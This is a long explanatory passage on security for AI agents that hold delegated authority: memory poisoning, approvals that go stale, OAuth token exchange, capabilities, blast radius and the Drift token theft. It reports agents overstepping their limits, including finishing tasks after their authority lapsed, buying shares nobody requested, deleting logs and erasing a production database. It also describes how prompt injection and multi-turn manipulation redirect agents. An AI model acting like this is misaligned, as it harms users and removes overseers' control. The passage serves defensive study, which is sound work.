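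The attack was much weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The attacker's behaviour then appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with the memory system Letta. With another system, Memora, it still appeared at least once in 45% of runs. Yang and colleagues did not test defences, but *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that routine shortening, summarizing and ranking of memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions.

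Some businesses already try this for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one would ask the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but this count of attempts does not show how many assistants complied.

If users share a memory store, one user's entries can reach another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which a pooled search returned one person's entries to another. Splitting the store, filtering by owner, or checking who owns the returned text could each block this. These ordinary access controls work here because the problem is ownership. They would not catch a false "company policy" that an attacker had used a malicious ticket to plant in a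 store meant for everyone.

### A conversation that goes off course

An attacker can also build up influence within one session. In October 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described an attack on agents that communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol, which supports long conversations with shared state. In one demonstration, a user's financial assistant asked a malicious outside research assistant for market news. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked a series of innocent-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

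The evidence consists of two staged demonstrations with no reported success rates, and Palo Alto Networks had not seen the attack in real use. Of the defences it suggests, signed identity cards would stop an impostor but not a genuine agent that had turned malicious. Comparing each message with the original request should catch a share purchase in the middle of a news query, but a clarifying question is much easier to pass off as part of the task. The strongest suggestion is to confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence.

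### Approved at 9:00, sent at 9:20

An agent's context, its credentials and the approvals it has received usually end at different times. The context lasts until the harness drops it, though memory can preserve parts of it indefinitely. A credential lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. An approval, meaning a person's agreement to a particular action, often has no stated end. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes one result as "lingering authority", where a permission given for one subtask remains valid after the subtask is over.

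Suppose a courier company's claims handler traces lost parcels for the shop. At 9:00 a supervisor approves a message that gives the handler a customer's name and home address. The agent holds the message until a tracking report arrives. At 9:10 the shop ends its contract with the courier and withdraws the handler's access to customer data. At 9:20 the report arrives and the agent sends the message.

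| | 9:00 | 9:10 | 9:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's context | Contains the approval | Still contains it | Still contains it |
| Agent's mail credential | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Recorded approval | "Allow" | "Allow" | "Allow" |
| Handler's right to the data | Yes | No | No |

Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The supervisor's decision was correct at 9:00 but out of date by 9:20, because a fact it depended on had changed. The shop kept that fact in another system, and the mail server checked only whether the agent had the right to send mail. A system that looked only for cancelled approvals would also have missed the change, because nobody had withdrawn this one.

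The problem is much older than agents. A conventional program can check a file and then open it after someone has replaced it. Agents tend to leave a longer gap between the check and the action because they wait for other tools and people, and the old approval stays in their context. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a test of 66 tasks for this weakness. When they combined three defences (rewritten prompts, merged tools and monitoring for changes), the share of vulnerable runs fell only modestly, from 12% to 8%.

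### Checking again when the action takes effect

A more direct remedy is to check authority when an action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change must confirm, in the same indivisible operation, that there is a complete and current justification for that exact change. A separate check one second earlier would still leave a short gap in which the authority could lapse.

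A justification has up to five parts: a live approval, the facts it depends on, any steps that must finish first, a match between the approved and actual action, and permission to use the chosen route. In the courier example, one of those facts is the handler's right to see customer data, so the check at 9:20 would fail.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. With $J$ for a justification and $s$ for a required part, the rule is

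$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ \mathrm{valid}(J,s)$$

and a weaker system might check only

$$\forall s\ \exists J:\ \mathrm{valid}(J,s).$$

Santos-Grueiro gives an example with two approvals. Approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and stays live after the ticket moves to version 8. Somebody gives approval 4 for version 8 but later withdraws it. The weaker check allows the change because it finds a live approval in the first justification and the current version in the second. The stronger check refuses the change because no live approval covers version 8. Machine-checked proofs confirm that the rule works as intended within Santos-Grueiro's model, though mixed justifications of this kind appeared only in cases built for the study.

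Approvals in real products can fail even when nothing changes after the user gives them. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that have been fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, three agent products used for coding and other tasks. In five, an approval remained in force after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script after the user had approved running it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something other than what the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common either fault is. But they suggest that a company should first make sure its approvals identify the exact action.

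Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice on their own when they lose authority, by giving five models 18 tasks and changing an approval or a related fact partway through. The instructions told each model to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Depending on the run, the model received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the models completed the task without authority when the service did not recheck that authority.

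| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused many requests as possible cyberattacks. The first column partly reflects changes that no model could have discovered without a signal. The last column is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models did so in at most half of theirs. Companies are evidently better off notifying their agents of changes than relying on them to check.

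A notice can still arrive too late. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then carry out the action without rechecking that it is still authorized. In paired tests, it applied 28 changes that had lost authorization during the pause. The model did not run between the loss of authorization and the action, so a more careful model would not have prevented this. With the commit-time check, the system refused all 28 changes.

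The design guarantees that perfect score, since the check and the scoring apply the same rule. The delay it adds and the legitimate work it blocks are better tests of whether companies could use it. Compared with a simpler authorization check, Santos-Grueiro's version added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. Strict matching also blocks some legitimate work. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen failed, because the first change gave the record a new version number.

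The courier example is harder to secure because one service tracks the handler's rights and another sends the mail. Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use reservation. The first service authorizes this exact message for a short time, and the second uses up the reservation as it sends. If the handler loses access just after the reservation is issued, the message can still go out until the reservation expires. Santos-Grueiro tested lifetimes of up to ten seconds, far shorter than twenty minutes. The check works only if someone has listed the handler's access as a condition of the approval, and it cannot stop a message that leaves by another route.

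### Retries and helpers that carry on

Old decisions can also still take effect in work that an agent has delegated. The support agent might ask the refund agent to return the price of a kettle, then discover that the customer had bought two. Unless the support agent cancels in time, the refund agent will carry out the original request, which was reasonable when it arrived. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, list this among the reasons why checking the first call in a job is not enough. They add that an agent may still have a stored copy of data after losing the right to read the original.

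Retries raise a similar problem. If the payment service times out during a refund, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through, and a second attempt may pay the customer twice. Ordinary software attaches the same identifier to every attempt so that the service can recognize a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might split the refund into two payments or offer store credit through a different tool, and then the identifiers no longer match.

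Commit-time authorization solves this only if the approval is single-use, because a reusable approval may still be valid for the second attempt. Several agents working on one task also need a shared allowance. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes one purchase, and the agent asks two helpers to make it, each with permission to buy one item. Both helpers stay within their own limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, each helper must reserve the purchase in a shared record before it acts, and the reservation must stay in place while the outcome is unknown. Withdrawing a credential during that time can block another attempt, but it does not cancel a request the service has already received.

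### A fresh start for every task

One way to reduce these problems is to have agents carry less forward. The Unmitigated Risk blog post *From Persistent to Ephemeral* proposes giving an agent a new identity for each task, with only the permissions for that task and automatic expiry at the end. A reader, Mark Novak, objected that the service vouching for all these identities would have to be extremely fast and reliable. The post offers no measurements.

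The proposal deals well with credentials that outlive their task, but does less about context and approvals that persist. The post's sample policy lets an identity last 30 minutes, so an agent that received one at 9:00 could still send the courier message at 9:20. The post's main example is an attack on Google's Gemini in which instructions from a calendar event entered the assistant's memory and took effect in a later conversation. Removing those instructions would have required not only a new credential but also a fresh context with no memory from earlier tasks.

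Turning off an agent's memory takes away useful information. In the tests by Yang and colleagues that began with about 50 earlier conversations, agents could answer 64% to 77% of questions about those conversations from memory, even after an attack. Without memory, they would have had to guess. Turning memory off also doesn't guarantee a fresh start, because agents can read files that earlier agents left behind. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites experiments in which some agents passed on harmful goals through shared files after researchers had disabled their memory.

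Less drastic designs limit what memory may contain and how it may be used. *Zombie Agents* recommends recording where each entry came from, keeping untrusted data apart from instructions, and checking any tool call that a stored memory has influenced. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a system that shares reusable experience between users but keeps personal preferences separate. The shop could reasonably compromise by starting each ticket with an empty context and a new credential, and letting the agent keep only working procedures that an employee has reviewed. The agent would then find a customer's earlier complaints in the customer database, with a date and an author, instead of in its own notes.

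## Whose authority does an agent use when it acts?

A new credential for every ticket keeps old permissions out of new tasks, but someone still has to decide whose name and permissions it carries. The shop's support agent could use an employee's login, an account shared by several programs, its own identity, or a token that names both the agent and the employee it works for. The payment service may issue the same refund in all four cases, but the choice affects how much the service can check before paying and how much an investigator can learn from the log.

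### Four names for one request

Suppose an employee, Ana, runs the support desk and passes the kettle ticket to the agent. The quickest arrangement is for the agent to use Ana's login, through her password or an open browser session. Security engineers call this impersonation, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines as having all of another party's rights within some context while being indistinguishable from that party. According to South, services often log an agent's requests exactly as if the user had made them. The hardest case is an agent that clicks and types on web pages as a person would, because it bypasses the controls on APIs and a website can hardly distinguish its clicks from the user's.

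A shared account or API key at least separates software from people. But the payment service can't identify which program sent a request or on whose behalf, and every program with the key has the same permissions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. The survey comes from Gravitee, which sells API management software, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

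The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, is one way to do this. Before issuing a certificate, the accompanying software, SPIRE, checks facts about the program, such as which system account runs it and which software image it came from. Another program on the same machine therefore can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it. This arrangement suits a scheduled job that no particular person requested. It is less suitable for Ana's ticket, because the payment service would apply the agent's permissions even if Ana had no right to make refunds.

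With the fourth arrangement, delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and presents a token stating that it acts for Ana.

| The agent uses | What the payment service can tell | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | The request apparently comes from Ana | Ana |
| A shared account | The request comes from some support program | The shared account |
| Its own identity | The request comes from this agent | The agent |
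| A token naming both | The request comes from this agent, acting for Ana | Ana and the agent |

A token that names one person is a poor fit for an agent that serves a group. South describes a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it may post them where colleagues who aren't allowed to see them will read them. The agent would be safer if it used only data that everyone in the channel may read, but agents have no standard method for determining which data that is.

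### What an access token permits

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing her password. The program sends her to an authorization server, where she logs in and sees the access the program is requesting. If she agrees, the server issues the program an access token. The token's scope is a list of short labels, such as "orders" or "refunds", and each service defines what its labels mean.

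A scope approves a kind of action. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that agents can take actions nobody listed in advance, and that a token's contents stay fixed while circumstances change. A scope also doesn't determine what Ana herself may do, so the payment service still has to look up her permissions.

The Model Context Protocol began without authentication and later adopted OAuth. Its authorization rules cover the connection between the agent's software and the server that offers the tools. If that server must call a payment system, it needs separate authority, and South found that developers often wrote custom code for this step. The protocol also let programs register themselves automatically, which made new agents easy to connect but created clients with no link to an accountable developer.

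Otsuka and colleagues write that, as of April 2026, an agent that had authenticated to a tool server could reach every tool on it without a separate credential check for each one. Tool calls also carried no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified them. Developers can add finer rules on the server, but the designers of the payment system behind it cannot assume that anyone has.

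### From Ana to the payment service

The support agent can't make refunds, so it asks the refund agent, which calls the payment service. If Ana's original token travelled along this chain, each program would receive all the permissions in it. Token exchange avoids this by letting a program send the authorization server a token it has received and request a new one suited to the next service.

The request must include a subject token, which identifies the person on whose behalf the program is asking. It can also include an actor token, which identifies the program that will act. The authorization server checks the tokens and decides what to issue. Ana's token may contain a field called `may_act`, which identifies a program allowed to act for her.

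In simplified form, the three tokens might look like this:

| Field | Ana to support agent | Support agent to refund agent | Refund agent to payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended recipient (`aud`) | support-agent | refund-agent | payment-service |
| Subject (`sub`) | ana | ana | ana |
| Current actor (`act`) | none | support-agent | refund-agent |
| Earlier actor (nested `act`) | none | none | support-agent |
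| Scope | tickets, customers, refunds | refunds | refunds |
| Expires | 17:00 | 9:10 | 9:06 |

If the refund agent calls the payment service with its own account instead of exchanging the token, the record omits Ana. If the agent exchanges the token but sends a subject token without an actor token, delegation is impossible under the standard. The new token then names only Ana, so the record omits the agents.

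Even with the complete third token, the payment service may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Jones and colleagues set this limit and describe earlier actors as "informational only". The shop could therefore see in its log that a refund began with an agent that reads customers' tickets, but it could not use the nested field to refuse such refunds.

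None of the three tokens contains the limits on the task. Ana handed over a ticket about one £40 kettle, but the third token would permit a refund of any amount on any order Ana is allowed to refund. The order number and amount appear only in the message from one agent to the other, and they might be wrong because a model made a mistake or because the ticket was false.

Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that the new token has fewer permissions than the old one. The standard leaves that decision to the authorization server. The exchange happens only once, so extending Ana's token would not extend the tokens derived from it, and revoking hers might not revoke them.

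### Tying the token to a key

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning anyone with a copy can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, sets out a standard way to prevent this.

1. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key. It signs its token request with the private key and includes the public one.
2. The authorization server issues a token tied to that public key.
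3. For every later request, the software signs a new proof. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service refuses the request if the signature or any of these details fails to match.

A thief who copies only the token can't use it without the private key. The refund agent doesn't have that key either, so it can't use the support agent's token and has to obtain its own.

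The proof does not cover the body of the request, so the same proof would be valid for a refund of £40 or £4,000. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the scheme simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect it in transit. They also warn that whoever controls the software can sign proofs in advance. A bank employee, for example, could sign some on an office computer and use them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has recently issued.

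The binding also fails if an attacker can run code inside the client, because that code can use the key to sign its own requests. A prompt injection can have much the same effect without running any code. If a malicious ticket causes the model to generate a refund request, the harness signs that request with the correct key, as it would for a legitimate ticket.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

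Programs misused valid authority long before language models existed. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

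Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority: the user who ran it and the permission attached to the compiler itself. When the compiler opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for permission that applies to whatever a program does without the program having to select it.

The obvious fixes had problems. The compiler could not refuse every file in the system directory, because some users had legitimate access to it. A list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

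Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not direct the output there.

The shop's refund agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the shop's authority but takes the order number from a ticket anyone could have written. With ambient authority over refunds, it can refund whichever order the ticket mentions. With capabilities, the shop's website could attach to the ticket a reference to an order from the customer's own account, and the agent could refund only that order. The customer could still lie about the double charge, but could not get the agent to refund a stranger's order.

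The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that manages purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To reduce friction, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses crafted requests to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the log looks legitimate because the attacker acted under a trusted agent's identity.

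The agencies call this a confused deputy, though it also involves an ordinary break-in, because the attacker has taken over one of the agent's tools. In another of their examples, which is closer to Hardy's, an agent that installs security patches can write to files across a company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

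Checking the insider's permissions as well as the agent's would have blocked the deletion. A token that names both the user and the agent makes this check possible, which is a good reason to prefer delegation over a shared account. However, the check can't stop an action that the user has permission to take but never requested.

### Valid credentials, unintended refund

Ana is allowed to make refunds, and the agents are allowed to act for her. Even if a ticket contains a prompt injection, the payment service receives an unexpired token with the right names and a valid signature.

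Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most fundamental gap in agent identity. In their terms, credentials authenticate a container, such as a token or certificate, but not the model's instructions or its reason for making the next tool call. A prompt injection can therefore redirect an agent halfway through a session without invalidating any of its credentials. More advanced cryptography doesn't solve this. Special hardware can prove that a machine is running the approved code, but that code includes a model, and malicious text in a stranger's ticket can still redirect it.

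Credentials have a similar limit when people use them. A fraudster could trick Ana into making a refund under her own login. But she would at least know she had made it, whereas an agent can use a token in her name to make a refund she doesn't know about.

A signature is better evidence of intent when it covers a particular action. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which keeps one signed record of a user's instruction and another of the exact purchase she approves. The second record is strong evidence that she agreed to that purchase. But for tasks she has authorized in advance, the agent can generate the second record itself, provided the purchase precisely meets her conditions. The evidence is then only as specific as those conditions, and an instruction such as "Buy a kettle for under £50" would cover many different products.

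### Putting the task into the token

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, has received several drafts about agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires after six months.

Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, addresses the problem of losing the user and the task between steps. A transaction token is a short-lived signed token that accompanies one job through a company's internal services. Raut's version adds information about the agents involved. When a job passes to another agent, that agent should request a replacement token before it calls the next service. A central token service issues the replacement under fixed rules. In the refund case, the main fields would change as follows:

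| Field | Support agent's token | Refund agent's token | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | ana | ana | Cannot change |
| `act` | support-agent | support-agent | Cannot change |
| Scope | refunds | refunds | Can only shrink |
| First agent | support-agent | support-agent | Cannot change |
| Latest agent | support-agent | refund-agent | Updated for each new agent |
| Number of agent steps | 1 | 2 | Rises by one for each new agent |

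The token can also have a field for details of the transaction. Raut's example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and the shop could use the field for a £40 refund on one order. The payment service could then refuse a larger amount, which it can't do if the scope is just "refunds". This protects the details after the token service has issued the token, but they could already be wrong. For example, the shop's software might have copied the wrong order number from a false ticket.

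The draft has other gaps. If an agent passes on its old token instead of requesting a new one, the next service receives a token with an outdated count and the wrong agent listed as the latest. With three or more agents, the agent fields identify only the first and the latest, so an investigator needs the token service's log to find the rest. The scheme also assumes one token service for the whole trust domain (the systems that share a security policy). Raut's draft is an individual proposal for information only, and the October 2026 version expires in May 2027.

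The `act` field in Raut's draft always identifies the agent that obtained the original access token, while in token exchange it identifies the current agent and changes at each step. A service that accepts both kinds of token could easily apply a rule to the wrong agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another individual draft, notes that existing standards define no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types.

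### Tokens that can only shrink

Raut's scheme needs a central service to enforce its rules. Other token designs let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. South names two, Macaroons and Biscuits. A Macaroon does this with a chain of signatures:

$$s_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,\mathrm{id}),\qquad s_i=\mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1},c_i)$$

Here $K$ is the issuer's secret key, $\mathrm{id}$ identifies the token, and $c_i$ is the restriction added at step $i$. HMAC is a function that can be calculated with the right key but can't practically be reversed. The support agent might start with a token for refunds and add "only this order" and "at most £40". It then passes the refund agent the restrictions and only the final signature. The refund agent can add another restriction by calculating the next signature, but it can't remove one, because that would require an earlier signature it never received.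 The payment service uses $K$ to recalculate the chain and check that the final signature matches.

This limits what a confused or compromised refund agent can do. It gives less protection against a compromised support agent, which can leave out the restrictions and pass on everything it has. The payment service must also be able to interpret each restriction, and Otsuka and colleagues report that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions from one step to the next. South adds that there is no clear way to cancel these tokens immediately once agents have passed them along. One partial remedy is to limit how many operations each token allows.

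Ibrahim and Li of Huawei propose making more of the authorization decision when an agent makes a request. They treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". An authorization system stores who has delegated what to whom and checks that chain at the time of the request. The agent needs a valid delegation, and the company's existing rules must also allow the action. This handles changing circumstances better than a fixed token does, but services need access to an up-to-date record of every delegation.

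### Credentials the model never sees

A model that has a token in its context might reveal it to an attacker, so Raut's draft requires the software around the model to obtain and exchange tokens and to keep credentials out of the model's context and output. The harness can do this work, or a separate gateway can add the token as a request leaves the agent. The model can then request a refund and receive the result without seeing the token. The model must also be unable to skip the token exchange or call it as a tool.

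Otsuka and colleagues describe a related design, a kind of credential broker called a token vault. The vault stores the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to each one. To call a service, the agent presents the reference, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. If an attacker tricks the model into printing its entire context, the output contains no lasting credential.

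These designs are worth having because they remove a direct way to steal the credential, but an attacker can still use it through the agent. If an injected instruction makes the model request the wrong refund, a broker that checks only the reference will attach a valid token. The broker is then a confused deputy itself. To prevent this, it needs the same information as the payment service about who wants the refund and for which order.

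### When the next agent belongs to another company

Much of this technology already works within a single company. South's October 2025 paper concludes that existing OAuth methods suit agents that use several tools under one company's login system while the user is present. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards together in production.

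Checking authority is harder when the shop's support agent asks the courier's agent to trace a parcel. The courier has its own authorization server, which may have no reason to trust tokens from the shop. The two companies may also use "parcels" for different permissions. SPIRE can't easily help, because its checks depend on controlling the machines that run the agent, and the courier doesn't control the shop's. Even if the token lists Ana and two agents, the courier needs a way to verify that the shop compiled the list correctly.

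One IETF proposal that South describes would let the courier's authorization server exchange the shop's token for one of its own that still identifies Ana and the original program. The courier would still have to decide whether to trust the shop's server, and the companies would need to match up their separate logs after an incident.

Authority is harder to prove when the delegation chain is longer. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove which person authorized which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth step. Macaroons and Biscuits solve parts of the problem, so a large part of what is missing is a common format that many services accept. In Gravitee's survey, only 24.4% of organizations had full visibility into communication between their agents, which suggests that many companies could not reconstruct a long chain even informally.

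Standards for agent authorization are being developed, but none is final. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Its authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, so the approach has support from firms that could implement it. The first version, which Otsuka and colleagues reviewed, had only a placeholder for its security analysis. After three revisions, an IETF working group adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a working-group document had replaced it. A separate draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), combines identity across companies, evidence of consent and delegation over several steps. It was still at its first version in July 2026.

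For some jobs, the shop can avoid the problem by passing on less authority. To find a parcel, its agent could contact the courier under the shop's own account. The courier would need to know only that the shop had sent the parcel, and the shop could record that Ana's ticket had prompted the question. Before redirecting the parcel to a new address, though, the courier should also want evidence that the customer had agreed.

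## How far can the damage from one agent spread?

Even careful delegation sometimes fails, and the harm then depends on what the agent can reach and do. Security engineers call this the agent's blast radius, which covers the systems and data that one compromised or mistaken agent could harm and the actions it could wrongly take. Blast radius measures how much damage a failure could do, not how likely the failure is. An agent that fails once in ten years may still be the shop's biggest risk if it has unrestricted access to the payment system.

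For the shop's support agent, the parts of the blast radius look like this:

| Part | The shop's support agent |
|---|---|
| Systems it reaches directly | Tickets, customer records, outgoing mail |
| Systems it reaches through other agents | Payments, through the refund agent |
| Actions it can take or cause there | Read records, send messages, obtain refunds |
| Speed | As many requests as the services accept |
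| Time until someone cuts its access | Until an employee notices, or its token expires |
| Whether the shop can undo the effects | Sometimes for a refund, never for an email |

It is easy to overlook what an agent can do through other agents. An auditor may see that the support agent has no permissions on the payment system, but if the refund agent usually agrees to its requests, refunds belong in the support agent's blast radius. So does anything the refund agent can obtain from a third agent, unless some service along the way checks the request against better evidence than the previous agent's message.

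The time until someone cuts an agent's access includes noticing the problem and shutting the agent out. A company can rehearse the second step, but noticing the problem is harder because an agent with valid credentials may look as if it is doing its job.

### Two systems and a new path

Connecting an agent to a second system adds more than that system's contents to the blast radius, because the agent can move instructions and data between the two systems. Before the shop had an agent, anyone could write to its ticket system, but only employees acted on the tickets. The customer database held home addresses, but strangers had no way to query it. Once an agent can read tickets, look up customers and send email, a stranger could submit a ticket with instructions that get the agent to reply with a customer's address.

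An agent that reads from $a$ systems and sends to $b$ others creates up to $a \times b$ paths for data. The support agent reads from two systems (tickets and customer records) and sends to two (the mail server and the refund agent), so it creates up to four paths. If the shop also lets it read supplier contracts, the total rises to six. The employee who approves this would probably consider who should read contracts, but might not know that a colleague gave the agent permission to send email months earlier.

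The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. He argues that the only reliable way to prevent attackers from stealing data through such an agent is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send is generally the easiest to remove. He doesn't consider a filter that stops 99% of attacks good enough, because attackers will look for the ones it misses. This standard is stricter than the one companies apply to most risks, but it makes sense when attackers can try again with almost no effort.

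A support agent that can't write to customers is not much use, but the shop could let it send email only to the address in the customer's record. A stranger could then no longer use a ticket to have a reply sent to their own address, though customers who had changed their address would need help from an employee.

### Fifty records a second

Speed and time combine by simple multiplication. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an attacker controls an agent that reads 50 customer records a second, without reading any record twice. The number of records exposed is

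$$E=\min(N,\ rt,\ kc)$$

where $N$ is the number of records the agent can reach, $r$ is the number it reads per second, and $t$ is the number of seconds until someone cuts its access. If the shop limits how many records the agent may read in one task, $c$ is that limit and $k$ is the number of tasks the attacker can start. Without a limit, the last term drops out.

| Access lasts | No limit | 200 records per task, one task | 200 records per task, a new task every minute |
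|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 45,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 8 hours | 1,440,000 | 200 | 96,000 |

Without a limit, the agent keeps reading records until someone stops it or it has read them all. If the shop had 300,000 customers, the agent would read all their records in 100 minutes. A limit of 200 records would stop it after four seconds, even if nobody noticed the attack.

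A per-task limit is much weaker if the attacker can start more tasks. At the shop, every ticket starts a task, and anyone can submit a ticket. One malicious ticket a minute would expose 96,000 records in a working day, so the shop would also want a limit across tasks.

A rate of 50 records a second may be realistic. Okta's *AI Agent Security* puts agents at 5,000 operations a minute, or about 83 a second, compared with 50 a minute for a typical application. Okta sells identity software, and its overview doesn't explain how it got these figures. An agent that waits for a language model to choose every call would struggle to work that fast, but it may not need to, because one call can return thousands of records. In an August 2025 theft, the thieves ran a query for up to 10,000 customer support cases. If every request returned that many records, NIST's example limit of 83 requests in five minutes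 would still let through 830,000, so a useful limit has to count records as well as requests.

The sum leaves out how sensitive the records are. Exposing the address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband does more harm than exposing two hundred addresses from a newsletter list. The sum also covers only reading. Okta cites an agent at the software company Replit that erased 1,206 executive records from a live database within seconds in July 2025, and a limit on reading would not have prevented that.

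The sum also doesn't distinguish harm that a company can repair from harm that it can't. The blog post *Semantic transactions* borrows a distinction from research on distributed systems. A compensatable step has a matching action that reverses its effect for business purposes, although the records may not return exactly to their earlier state. A pivot step has no such action, so once it takes effect, the job can only go forward. Writing a note on a ticket is compensatable because the shop's agent can correct the note later, but emailing an address to a stranger is a pivot step because the agent can't get it back.

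The post describes systems that hold outgoing actions in a queue, called an outbox, until a monitor has checked the whole task. In its opening scenario, an agent prepares a $340,000 transfer because of text hidden in an invoice file, and the monitor cancels the transfer before it is sent. Holding actions back works less well when the agent needs an outside reply to continue. For example, the shop's agent can't find a parcel if its question to the courier has to wait until the task is finished.

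### Thieves who use the access themselves

Some of the damage attributed to agents involves no mistake by a model. In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to steal data from many companies. These companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), the thieves breached Salesloft and stole OAuth tokens, including refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Short-lived access tokens offer little protection if a thief also has the refresh token.

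In the main account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the thefts from Salesforce began on 8 August, or possibly earlier, and continued until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after their first known use. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

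Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud services and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, so the blast radius could extend to systems that nobody had connected to Drift. Revoking Drift's tokens would not disable an Amazon key that a thief had found in a support case, so the investigators advised the affected companies to also find and replace any exposed credentials.

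The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection, which they used on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The narrower permission limited the damage, because they could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". The tokens did come from that agent, but the account by Larsen and colleagues includes no decision by Drift's model. The thieves sent database queries under Drift's authority, and they could have done the same with tokens from a conventional calendar application. Okta attributes the breach to tokens that someone should have revoked months earlier. Google's account gives no issue dates for the tokens, so it doesn't settle whether Okta is right.

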